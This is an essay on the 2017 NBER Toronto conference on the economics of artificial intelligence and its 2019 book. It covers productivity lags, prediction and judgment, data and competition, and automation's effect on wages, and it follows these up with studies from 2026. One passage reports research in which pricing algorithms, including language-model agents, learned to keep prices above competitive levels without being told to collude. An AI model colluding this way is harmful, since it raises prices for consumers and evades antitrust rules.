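# The 2017 Toronto conference on the economics of artificial intelligence and its 2019 book

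## The 2017 conference and how it became a book

On September 13 and 14, 2017, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), in Toronto. The conference has met every year since. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto organized the 2017 meeting and edited the resulting book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, which the University of Chicago Press published in May 2019. The contributors tried to work out how economists should study a technology that few firms had yet adopted. Most of the book is about how AI affects business decisions, productivity, jobs and the distribution of income, and a smaller part is about machines that would match or surpass people at everything.

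The NBER, founded in 1920, is a private, non-profit and non-partisan American organization that circulates the work of economists from many universities. The three organizers were NBER research associates and taught at the Rotman School of Management, the University of Toronto's business school. Agrawal taught entrepreneurship, Gans strategic management, and Goldfarb marketing. Money for the conference and the book came from the Sloan Foundation, a New York philanthropy that funds science, from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and from the Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups at the University of Toronto. In the acknowledgments of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) also credit Danny Goroff of the Sloan Foundation with advice that improved the agenda, and name the NBER's digitization initiative as an early supporter.

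### Two days in Toronto

In 2016 the White House issued several reports on what AI might do to the economy. Economists had written little on the subject, and most of what they had written was based on older technologies such as factory robots. The book's *Introduction*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reproduces the invitation they sent in the hope of changing this. It asked recipients to think back to 1995, when the internet was about to transform many industries, and to imagine that the leading economists had met then to plan research on it. The organizers believed AI now offered the same opportunity, and they were gathering thirty economists to "scope out the research agenda for the next 20 years". Their analogy assumes that AI would spread through the economy over decades, much as the internet did, and much of the book makes the same assumption.

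Guests who accepted had to write up ideas on a topic within their expertise, and each paper had a discussant, a second economist who responds to it in public. The organizers wanted open questions more than finished results and left the speakers free to speculate. The program, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists fourteen papers with discussants, most in 45-minute slots. Some of the titles read like assigned topics, such as "Privacy", "Trade", "Market Design" and "Income Distribution". The NBER's summary of the event, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), has no abstract for six of the fourteen talks.

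Wednesday began with talks on innovation and productivity. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern spoke first, on AI as a new method of invention. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson then asked why measured productivity growth had halved during a decade of impressive technology. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla spoke at lunch, and afterward the organizers presented their theory of prediction and judgment. Late in the afternoon, Susan Athey of Stanford, Austan Goolsbee of Chicago and Lawrence Summers of Harvard, a former US Treasury secretary, spoke on an hour-long panel about AI and policy making.

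Three leading researchers in deep learning, the family of methods behind AI's recent progress, joined the economists for dinner: Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Google, Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon and Apple. They told the economists what the technology could do and what they expected of it. Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia, one of the discussants, later wrote that he found "the scientists' views compelling" on the possibility that people might end up no better than machines at anything.

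Thursday's speakers covered income distribution, long-run growth, market competition and employment, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman responded to a talk on behavioral economics. (The NBER's online program lists some speakers with positions they took later; in 2017 Brynjolfsson and Rock were still at MIT and Anton Korinek was at Johns Hopkins.) A week after the conference, the organizers posted recordings of every talk on Gans's blog, in Digitopoly's *Videos from the Economics of AI Conference* (2017), and called the event the "first fully fledged conference" on the subject. The economist Tyler Cowen (2017) linked to the recordings from his own blog and wrote that he had commented on the paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. The book also includes a chapter by Cowen.

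### From the program to the book

Cowen was one of five discussants who have chapters in the book. Twelve of the fourteen talks went into the book. They make up half of its twenty-four chapters, and the rest came from outside the main program.

| Part in the conference | Chapters in the book |
|---|---|
| Talk on the program (12) | Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson; Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb; Cockburn, Henderson and Stern; Aghion, Jones and Jones; Sachs; Korinek and Stiglitz; Varian; Tucker; Goldfarb and Trefler; Athey; Milgrom and Tadelis; Camerer |
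| Discussant (5) | Taddy; Trajtenberg; Stevenson; Cowen; Jin |
| Policy panel only (1) | Goolsbee |
| Paper not on the program (6) | Agrawal, McHale and Oettl; Acemoglu and Restrepo; Bessen; Furman; Galasso and Luo; Raj and Seamans |

The editors say they added a few papers that nobody had presented, because the ideas had come up in discussion. The NBER's conference page lists three of these alongside the presented papers: James Bessen's on jobs, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans's on data, and one by Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl on scientific discovery. The page omits the addition that mattered most for later research, a chapter on automation and work by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. Neither of them appears on the program, yet their chapter is among the longest in the book.

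Two of the conference talks are not in the book. David Autor of MIT presented joint work with Anna Salomons of Utrecht. They found that employment falls in industries whose productivity rises but grows in the economy as a whole. The absence of their work is a loss, because they had data on 19 countries over more than 35 years and the part of the book on jobs relies heavily on theory. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern, gave the other talk, arguing that nothing in technology itself forces growth to slow down, although institutions might. He published his paper elsewhere. His discussant, Manuel Trajtenberg of Tel Aviv, wrote a chapter that starts from Mokyr's paper and then discusses the winners and losers from new technology, and the strain on democracy when that division coincides with a political one.

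Summers, Khosla and the three AI researchers did not write for the book, so the views of the people who knew most about where the technology was heading appear only at second hand. Matt Taddy, a statistician, explains the technology instead. The editors set their authors few other constraints. Cowen's chapter is five pages long, and the one by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones is forty-six. Betsey Stevenson of Michigan, who had been Autor's discussant, wrote seven pages that separate two worries people tend to treat as one: how people would find fulfilling ways to spend their time if robots took their jobs, and how a society would share out the income.

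The NBER's stated aim is to present economic facts and their interpretation "without policy recommendations". Before it publishes a book, its president must run a review for such recommendations and give the directors forty-five days to object. Discussants from outside the NBER are exempt. The rule probably explains why several authors analyse the effects of a basic income (a cash payment to everybody) or a shorter patent without saying whether governments should adopt it. Authors still expressed opinions, however. Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, writes in his chapter, "We need more artificial intelligence."

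### Three meanings of AI

The term "artificial intelligence" has different meanings in different chapters, and the editors distinguish three. Most authors mean machine learning, a branch of computational statistics in which a program learns patterns from data. The editors treat it as a tool for prediction, which they define broadly as using information one has to fill in information one lacks. By this definition, predictions include a forecast of next month's sales, the label "cat" on a photograph, and the French translation of an English sentence.

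A few authors use "artificial intelligence" to mean artificial general intelligence. The editors define that term more loosely than many later writers, applying it to machines that equal or exceed human intelligence. It is now common to reserve it for machines that equal human intelligence across all domains, and to use "superintelligence" for machines that exceed it. No chapter is mainly about artificial general intelligence, but the editors think its economic consequences are worth exploring whether it arrives soon, in a millennium or never. The NBER calls it "still-hypothetical" in its description of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

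The remaining meaning is automation, in which machines take over work that people did. The editors object a little to this usage, since automation can come from a conveyor belt as well as from AI. They include it because most of the existing evidence on "AI and jobs" is about industrial robots, including the evidence that Acemoglu and Restrepo use. Findings about a robot that welds car bodies do not automatically hold for a program that ranks loan applications, because the robot does very little prediction and the program does no physical work.

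### Four themes

The editors arranged the chapters under four headings. Six chapters treat AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Trajtenberg, one of the Toronto speakers, introduced the concept with Timothy Bresnahan in a 1995 paper. Electricity is the standard example. Electric motors lowered factories' energy costs, but manufacturers gained more from being able to lay out and locate their factories in ways that steam had not allowed. If AI belongs in this class, its main benefits should likewise come from changes that firms have yet to make.

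Science may be one of the sectors AI changes. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern assembled a database of AI papers and patents and found a marked shift after 2009 towards applying machine learning in other fields, led at first by researchers outside the United States. They conclude that AI may change how people invent things, and they expect companies to race for control of large datasets. Their discussant, Matthew Mitchell of Toronto, asked whether inventors would then need more or less patent protection. They would need less if AI makes invention cheaper, because they would have less cost to recover, but more if it mainly makes imitation cheaper.

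The largest of the book's four parts has nine chapters on growth, jobs and inequality. Two terms recur in them, "labor share" and "Pareto improvement". The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. Suppose new machines raise national income from 100 to 120 and total wages from 60 to 66. Workers earn more, but the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An invention that makes a country richer while some of its workers lose their wages is not a Pareto improvement unless somebody compensates them. Economists in this part of the book disagree chiefly about how likely such losses are and whether workers would be compensated.

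The five chapters on regulation deal only with machine learning, and most focus on data. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, notes that one firm can use data without using them up, and that data have diminishing returns. The accuracy of a prediction grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm needs four times the data to double its accuracy. Varian also disputes the idea that big firms enjoy "data network effects". He says that a firm that studies its customers and improves its product is learning by doing, and that in his experience firms lack people who can analyze their data more often than they lack data. Judith Chevalier of Yale, responding to him, warns that antitrust authorities should weigh the pace of innovation as well as prices, since innovation probably matters more to consumers in high technology.

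Catherine Tucker of MIT asks what is new about privacy once firms use machine learning. Cheap storage lets data last longer than the people they describe, firms can use the data for purposes nobody originally had in mind, and one person's data can reveal facts about others, as a genetic test does about relatives. Ginger Zhe Jin of Maryland adds that firms avoid much of the cost of handling data carelessly, because outsiders can rarely see what a firm did with the data or trace a particular harm to it.

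Goldfarb and Daniel Trefler, writing on trade, say that a government could in theory gain by favoring its own AI industry, but only if data and knowledge stay largely within national borders. They counted authors at a major AI research conference and found that China's share rose from 10 percent in 2012 to 24 percent in 2017. In the last chapter of this part, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo consider who should pay when an autonomous machine does harm. As users do less, liability is likely to move towards producers. But as long as a system needs a human supervisor, the law has to give the supervisor a reason to pay attention.

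The remaining four chapters are about economics as a discipline. Athey expects machine learning to change empirical work soon, mainly by letting algorithms choose among many statistical models, though economists will still have to tell cause from correlation. Paul Milgrom and Steven Tadelis describe uses of machine learning in auctions and online marketplaces. Colin Camerer of Caltech thinks a machine able to predict people's choices could serve as a "bionic patch" for their mistakes, or as "malware" that exploits them.

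The editors acknowledge that little could be measured because AI had barely spread. Their contributors either wrote pure theory or used a substitute for AI, usually factory robots. Raj and Seamans, both at New York University, found no public data on AI adoption, either for whole economies or for individual firms. The most complete source was a study by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, but academics had no access to the data. Robot data were also an incomplete substitute, since the standard figures, from the International Federation of Robotics, omit machines built for a single purpose and often combine regions.

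Agrawal and colleagues add that AI has no unit of performance like horsepower for engines or speed for chips. Statisticians can use such units to measure how much more buyers get for their money each year. National accounts also poorly measure intangible capital such as software and new ways of organizing work, which is where the benefits of a general purpose technology tend to begin. Given these measurement problems, the editors write, "we may never get answers".

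### Reception and later conferences

The journal *Prometheus* published a review of the book in June 2021, also titled *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its reviewer thought the volume "likely to remain the leading reference in this field for years to come", and a reviewer in *Economic Record* found nothing else like it among books on AI and the economy. The publisher quotes both reviews on its page for Agrawal and colleagues' book, and publishers choose favorable quotes. EconPapers, an index of economic research, counted 246 citations of the book as of May 13, 2026. The index lists the chapters separately, so this count probably misses many citations of individual chapters.

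A participant in the third conference, in 2019, who worked at the British innovation foundation Nesta, was more critical of the agenda. In *The Economics of AI Today*, published in The Gradient, he objected that economists treated progress in AI as a shock from outside the economy, although firms produce it with data, computing power and skilled labor. He also thought they paid too little attention to AI that fails, either through errors and bias or because workers ignore its recommendations. The same objections apply to much of the 2019 book.

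Goldfarb's notes on that third meeting, in Digitopoly (2019), show how quickly some of the ideas had settled and others had changed. Francois said that the approach of Acemoglu, Restrepo and Autor, who divide production into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one, had become the canonical way to think about AI. Bresnahan attacked it the same day as a poor guide to competition between whole systems of production. The keynote speakers, the investor Steve Jurvetson and Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, credited recent progress to computing power more than to data or algorithms. Goldfarb inferred that large firms might owe their market power to economies of scale in computation, whereas Varian and most of the others who wrote on regulation in the book had focused on data.

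Tucker joined the three founders as an organizer for the second conference, in September 2018. Some attendees in 2017 had called collusion between pricing algorithms "economist catnip", by which they meant it was fun but unlikely to matter much. The 2018 papers included one by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors on algorithms that learn to cooperate, according to NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The day before the 2018 conference, the organizers and Benjamin Jones taught the basics of the new field at a workshop NBER arranged for young scholars (NBER 2018). The workshop ran again in 2019 and 2020, and in 2020 both it and the conference were on Zoom. Agrawal, Korinek and Brynjolfsson ran a separate workshop at Stanford in September 2025 on transformative AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

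The NBER scheduled the tenth conference for September 23 and 24, 2026, in Toronto, again with funding from the Sloan Foundation. It chose China as the main subject, covering how the country creates, uses and regulates AI and how it compares with the rest of the world. The organizers now used an open call, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, instead of thirty invitations. They set a June deadline for completed papers and welcomed economists without NBER ties and those early in their careers.

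## The view that AI is cheap prediction and spreads slowly

Most of the book's contributors thought that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and that cheaper prediction adds little to output until firms have reorganized their work around it. Neither idea requires machines with general intelligence. Together they imply that a country could have remarkable AI for a decade or more and still grow slowly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in chapter 1 that the gains would come slowly, and the editors set out the economics of prediction in chapter 3.

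### The productivity paradox

US labor productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. In the later period, machines began to match people at tasks such as recognizing images, and technology share prices rose sharply. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered four explanations for why productivity grew slowly even as this happened.

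"False hopes" means the technology is less useful than people think, so productivity growth will stay low. "Mismeasurement" means the gains are real but statisticians miss them. For instance, a free map on a phone adds almost nothing to national income. "Redistribution" means a few firms capture the gains while others waste resources fighting for a share, so average productivity barely rises. "Implementation lags" means the gains are real but will come later.

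"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" finds a case for each explanation of the productivity slowdown but favors implementation lags, the only one under which both the optimists and the statisticians are right. Statisticians also missed many gains before 2005, so mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it became much worse, and the research the paper cites found little sign of that.

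A lag can arise because firms need time to buy enough of a new technology for it to matter. The authors put more weight on complementary investment, meaning the new skills, processes and business models that a firm needs before the technology pays off. They estimate, in a passage that Agrawal and colleagues quote, that the intangible assets built up around computers were about ten times as large as the investment in the hardware. If AI followed the same ratio, a firm that spent a million dollars on it would need to build about ten million dollars' worth of intangible assets.

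Even a technology that works may add little to productivity growth by itself. In the chapter's example, self-driving vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million. The same output would need 120 million private-sector workers instead of 122 million, so productivity would rise by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year if the change took a decade. Bringing annual productivity growth back from 1.3 to 2.8 percent would take about nine innovations of that size.

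Reorganizing also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's ten workers produce 100 units a month. The firm assigns one of them to redesign the others' work, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, because statisticians count the redesigner's hours but do not count the redesign as output. Later all ten return to production, and the better organization lifts output to 115. Statisticians now attribute the entire rise to productivity, although part of it came from the redesign, an asset the firm paid for. The three authors later named this dip and rebound the productivity J-curve. Syverson writes in a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, that with earlier technologies productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

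Rebecca Henderson of Harvard, who discussed the chapter, liked its serious attention to nebulous things such as a firm's culture, which are expensive and hard to change. But she thought the chapter might underestimate the consequences, and she worried about the transition for society as much as for firms.

Henderson's chapter with Cockburn and Stern applies the idea of a general purpose technology to research. If deep learning is a new method of invention, as their evidence from papers and patents suggested, scientists should do less testing of single hypotheses on small datasets and more searching of large datasets. There are early signs that they were right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) point to AlphaFold's use in protein research and to the apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem,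 one of the most famous in mathematics.

### Prediction and judgment

When the price of something falls, people use more of it and less of its substitutes, and the things used alongside it, its complements, become more valuable. The editors apply this to machine prediction. Its substitute is human prediction, and the complement that interests them most is judgment, which they define as working out how much each possible outcome of a decision is worth. Economists usually skip that step by assuming that people know their own payoffs.

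In the editors' model, a person chooses between a safe act, which has the same payoff in every state of the world, and a risky act, whose payoff depends on the state. Suppose the safe act yields 0, the risky act yields +10 in the good state and −10 in the bad one, and the two states are equally likely. Without a forecast, the risky act yields ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average, the same as the safe act. Someone with a perfect forecast takes the risk only in the good state and gains ½ × 10 = 5 on average. A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time predicts the good state half the time. Taking the risk in those cases yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, so the forecast is worth ½ × 6 = 3.

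These values hold only if the person knows which state is good. If they don't, even a perfect forecast that state A is coming is worth nothing, because A is as likely to mean −10 as +10. Judgment without a forecast is also worth nothing here, but the two together are worth 5.

Judgment takes effort, however. If that effort subtracts 4 from the payoff of each decision, it is worthwhile with a perfect forecast but not with one that is 80 percent accurate, so better prediction raises the demand for judgment. If it subtracts 6, it is not worthwhile even with a perfect forecast. The editors therefore find that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex settings, the person has to think about each state separately, so a machine that can tell a thousand states apart requires a thousand valuations. According to the NBER summary of the paper,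 the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment in such settings depends a great deal on whether better prediction allows firms to automate the decision.

Andrea Prat of Columbia, responding to the chapter, used university admissions as an example. An algorithm trained on past applicants and their later grades can predict who will do well in class. But nobody knows how admitting people with high grades affects the university in the long run. Prat thought progress in AI should push university leaders to ask what they want from their students, and that the leaders could not get the answer from AI.

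The model shows which skills should gain value, but not how soon. The editors later changed their minds about timing, writing "We were wrong" in the preface to *Power and Prediction* (2022), the sequel to their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They had concentrated on the falling cost of prediction and underestimated how hard it is to build the systems in which AI has to work. A firm gains a little by adding forecasts to an existing workflow and much more by redesigning a whole set of connected decisions, but the redesign takes longer and threatens people who have power under the old arrangement. This revised view is close to the argument of chapter 1.

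### Data, market power and collusion

Varian argued that the firm with the most data would not necessarily win every market, mainly because data used for prediction have diminishing returns. He cites the rule that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In an opinion poll, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, 1.5 with 4,000 and 0.8 with 16,000. He also pointed out that programs in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, kept improving while the set of training images stayed the same size, so the improvement must have come from algorithms, hardware and expertise. He objected to the phrase "data network effects" because data are useless until a firm works on them, whereas a telephone becomes more useful whenever somebody else buys one.

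Goldfarb and Trefler instead described a feedback loop in which a firm with more customers collects more data, predicts better, and so attracts still more customers. They can accept Varian's statistics and still disagree with him about markets, because the size of an advantage in accuracy does not determine how much it is worth. If everybody uses whichever search engine is slightly better, that search engine can win most of the market with a tiny advantage.

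The AI industry of 2026 is concentrated, but data may not be the main reason. Carollo and colleagues write that a handful of companies dominate the training of large language models in the United States, and that training a single leading model can take tens of thousands of specialized chips before anyone pays to use it. They cite polling from March 2026 in which fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used open-source models. Yet those models are improving quickly, and one estimate in the paper is that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, which should help latecomers. This evidence fits the economies of scale in computation that Goldfarb noticed in 2019 better than it fits either chapter.

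Chevalier's advice to weigh innovation as well as prices makes antitrust authorities' work harder in such an industry. While costs are falling, a takeover can seem harmless if authorities look only at prices, even if it removes the company that would have made the next advance.

Participants in 2017 had joked about algorithmic collusion as "economist catnip". A year later, Calvano and his co-authors showed that it could happen in a simulated market where two programs set prices against each other, according to the NBER summary. The programs used Q-learning, a kind of trial and error in which a program keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. They began with no knowledge of the market and consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one program undercut the other, the other responded with prices low enough to make undercutting unprofitable,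 which kept prices up. The result held with more sellers and with unequal costs. The programs had no agreement, which laws against price fixing mostly require.

A simulation with two sellers is much simpler than a real market, and the programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German gas stations that adopted pricing software. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both had adopted the software. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models also settled on high prices without being told to collude.

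### Productivity in 2026

American productivity growth has sped up since the book appeared. Syverson puts it at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and 2.2 percent since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted for a decade, income per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise, though growth would still be slower than in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6 percent, but Quartz (2026) reported 0.3 percent for the first quarter of that year, revised down from the government's first estimate of 0.8 percent. Over the full year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, close to the average since 2022.

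AI probably did not start the acceleration in productivity. Syverson notes in the Economic Innovation Group essay that it began when investment in AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusual rates. Carollo and colleagues also think that the causes mostly predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but this explains little of the national change.

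Syverson found a similar result when he compared sectors. Productivity growth accelerated more where firms had adopted more AI, but the correlation is weak enough that it could be chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity growth accelerated even though firms use little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice".

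Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, is more confident. Ma (2026), writing in Fortune, quotes him as saying that AI is making "a large contribution to productivity growth", because output in information and communications technology has risen while employment there has fallen. Those changes would raise output per worker whatever their cause, so they do not show that AI is responsible.

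### Firms that invested early

Data on individual firms support the lag thesis better. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found that American public companies that invested more in AI, measured by the share of employees with AI skills, have had faster productivity growth in recent years, though not in the decade before. From 2018 to 2024, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at firms whose AI share rose by one standard deviation more than average, according to a summary in *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026). Earlier trends, offshoring and the pandemic do not explain the difference. But this is still an association, and well-managed firms may be better both at hiring AI specialists and at growing.

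Brynjolfsson and his co-authors treated reorganization as a cost that firms must bear before they benefit from AI, but Babina and colleagues found that AI staff do much of the reorganizing. About 58 percent of AI jobs involve building "organization capital", lasting knowledge embedded in a firm's systems and processes, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. Babina writes in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains build up over several years and are especially strong at firms that started with little of this capital. If AI helps bring about the changes it depends on, the lag could be shorter than it was for electricity.

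McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the J-curve in manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. In Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, productivity fell at first among firms that adopted AI, while unfinished goods piled up and the firms bought robots and cut workers. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average. That average leaves out the firms whose investment never paid off, which matters to anyone deciding whether to adopt.

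Both studies mostly concern the kind of machine learning that the book discusses. Surveys cover more recent tools. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the firms in a survey of nearly 750 executives had invested in AI. A later article on the survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze and colleagues, 2026), calls adoption widespread but shallow and reports that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. The benefits may not have reached the accounts yet, or the executives may be overestimating them.

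### Code and shipped software

A lag should be easiest to observe in software, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The tools' effects shrink steadily between the first draft and the finished product.

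| Stage of work | Activity with all AI tools, as a multiple of activity without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

New apps have also multiplied in some big app stores, but total use of new apps has not risen. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are low quality or customers have not found them yet. Their data exclude software that companies write for internal use.

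They attribute the shrinkage to code being a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that more of one adds nothing without more of the other. For example, suppose output is Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is code and H is human review, both starting at 1. This formula has an elasticity of 0.25 and weights the two inputs equally. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

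Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. This is roughly what the editors' model predicts, since the machine's part became cheap and the scarce input was a person who could judge the result. In the model, a machine predicts and a person decides, which fits the newest coding agents less well because they complete tasks unsupervised and make many of the decisions along the way.

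Demirer attributes the results to ways of working designed before AI, according to MIT Sloan, and recommends smaller teams and more people on the final stages. Some firms already have such teams. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick 2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick writes that executives keep telling him a few groups of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive. Their companies have seen infighting and confusion over how to coordinate work, but no general productivity boom. These are anecdotes, and the multiples are probably too high, but the problem is the one Henderson raised in 2017.

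### Telling a lag from a false hope

The lag thesis allows for more than a decade of slow growth, so slow growth cannot settle whether the thesis is right, and some other test is needed. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was in wide use, this would not show that AI was having no effect.

Fast growth can also be misleading, because companies' enormous spending on data centers raises output whether or not anybody uses AI productively. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) have therefore proposed indicators for judging whether AI's effects are spreading beyond investment to jobs and productivity. As of July 2026, they saw only limited signs of a broad transformation.

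A better test is the order in which gains appear. If there is a lag, firms that invested early and reorganized should pull ahead first, after a delay, and the gains should then spread to later adopters and more industries. If the hopes were false, early investors should still have no gains after several years. Results from public companies and manufacturing already count against that strong form of false hopes. However, economists have not yet seen the gains spread, and without that spread they could remain real but too small to change national growth.

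The gap between code and releases offers a quicker test, since software firms can reorganize in months. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas expects restructuring, training and better tools to reveal the gains "sooner than later". If he is right, releases should start to catch up with code at the firms that have rebuilt their teams. If they do not, the human stages of the work would be a lasting limit on growth, as in the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

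## The dispute over jobs and inequality

Human work should keep its value as long as some stage of production needs people, the way software still needs human reviewers. The book's contributors disagree about how long that will last. Acemoglu and Restrepo think new kinds of work can replace the work machines take over, if enough of it appears. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens if machines can replace workers at every task, and how a government could then keep workers from ending up worse off.

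### Dividing work into tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) describe production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm assigns to a person or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, demand for labor falls, which they call the displacement effect. Suppose there are ten tasks, each receiving a tenth of all income, and people do seven of them. If output is 100, total wages are 70. If a machine takes over one of those seven, labor's share of income drops from 70 to 60 percent, and total wages drop to 60 unless output grows.

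Output usually grows, because firms automate to cut costs. Lower costs raise demand for the tasks people still do. Firms also accumulate more capital, which makes the remaining workers more productive, and they improve the machines they already have, which raises output without displacing more workers. In the example, wages return to 70 once output reaches about 117, but the labor share is still 60 percent. The worst machines for workers are therefore mediocre ones that are only slightly cheaper than human labor, since they take tasks away and add little output.

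Only new tasks that people do better than machines can restore the labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. If such a task replaces one of the four that machines now do, people again do seven of the ten tasks. If output has meanwhile risen to 110, wages are 77.

The new tasks may not arrive in time. Workers may also lack the skills for them, which slows the adjustment and reduces the productivity gains. Firms may automate too much and so neglect other technologies that would have raised productivity more.

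Evidence suggests that new tasks were already falling behind automation before generative AI. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) inferred the displacement and reinstatement effects from American industry data. They attribute the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

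Acemoglu later used the task framework to estimate the effect of AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. He expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labor, but to raise inequality among workers less than earlier automation had. His figures came from studies of early tools that predate coding agents, so the productivity estimate is probably too low. If it is right, the gain will do little to offset the displacement of workers.

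### Machines that replace workers

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, identify two ways new technology increases income inequality. Innovators earn a surplus, and the technology changes wages and the returns to capital for everyone else. They model the effect on wages of worker-replacing technology, meaning machines that are perfect substitutes for human labor. New tasks cannot help workers in this model, because machines could do those tasks just as well.

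The model is Y = F(K, H + M), where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Doubling all the inputs doubles output. Because human and machine labor are added together, they are interchangeable to an employer, and both earn the same wage, equal to what one more unit of labor adds to output.

In this version, output is Y = K^(1/3) (H + M)^(2/3), with K and H both at 100. The two kinds of labor together always earn two thirds of output, and capital earns one third.

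| Situation | Output | Human wages | Machine labor's income | Capital income | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine labor | 100 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 100 units of machine labor | 158.7 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 33% |
| The same, after capital doubles | 200 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33% |

Machine labor makes the economy 59 percent richer and human workers 21 percent poorer. Labor becomes plentiful relative to capital, so wages fall and the return on capital rises.

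Korinek and Stiglitz prove that, for each small addition of machine labor, capital gains exactly what existing labor loses. Human labor H and machine labor M both earn the wage F_L, and capital K earns the return F_K. These payments add up to total output F, so (H + M)F_L + K·F_K = F. One more unit of machine labor raises output by F_L and also earns F_L, so the other changes must cancel: (H + M)F_LL + K·F_KL = 0. The first term is existing labor's loss and the second is capital's gain. In the example, the first unit of machine labor lowers human workers' total wages by about 0.22 and raises capital owners' income by the same amount.

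High returns then attract investment. Once capital has doubled, it is no longer scarce and wages return to 66.7. But people's share of income stays at one third, and would approach zero if machine labor and capital kept growing together. Korinek and Stiglitz think this would not be so bad for workers who care only about their absolute income. The recovery in wages can be slow, and Korinek and Stiglitz cite research in which the capital stock takes decades to adjust.

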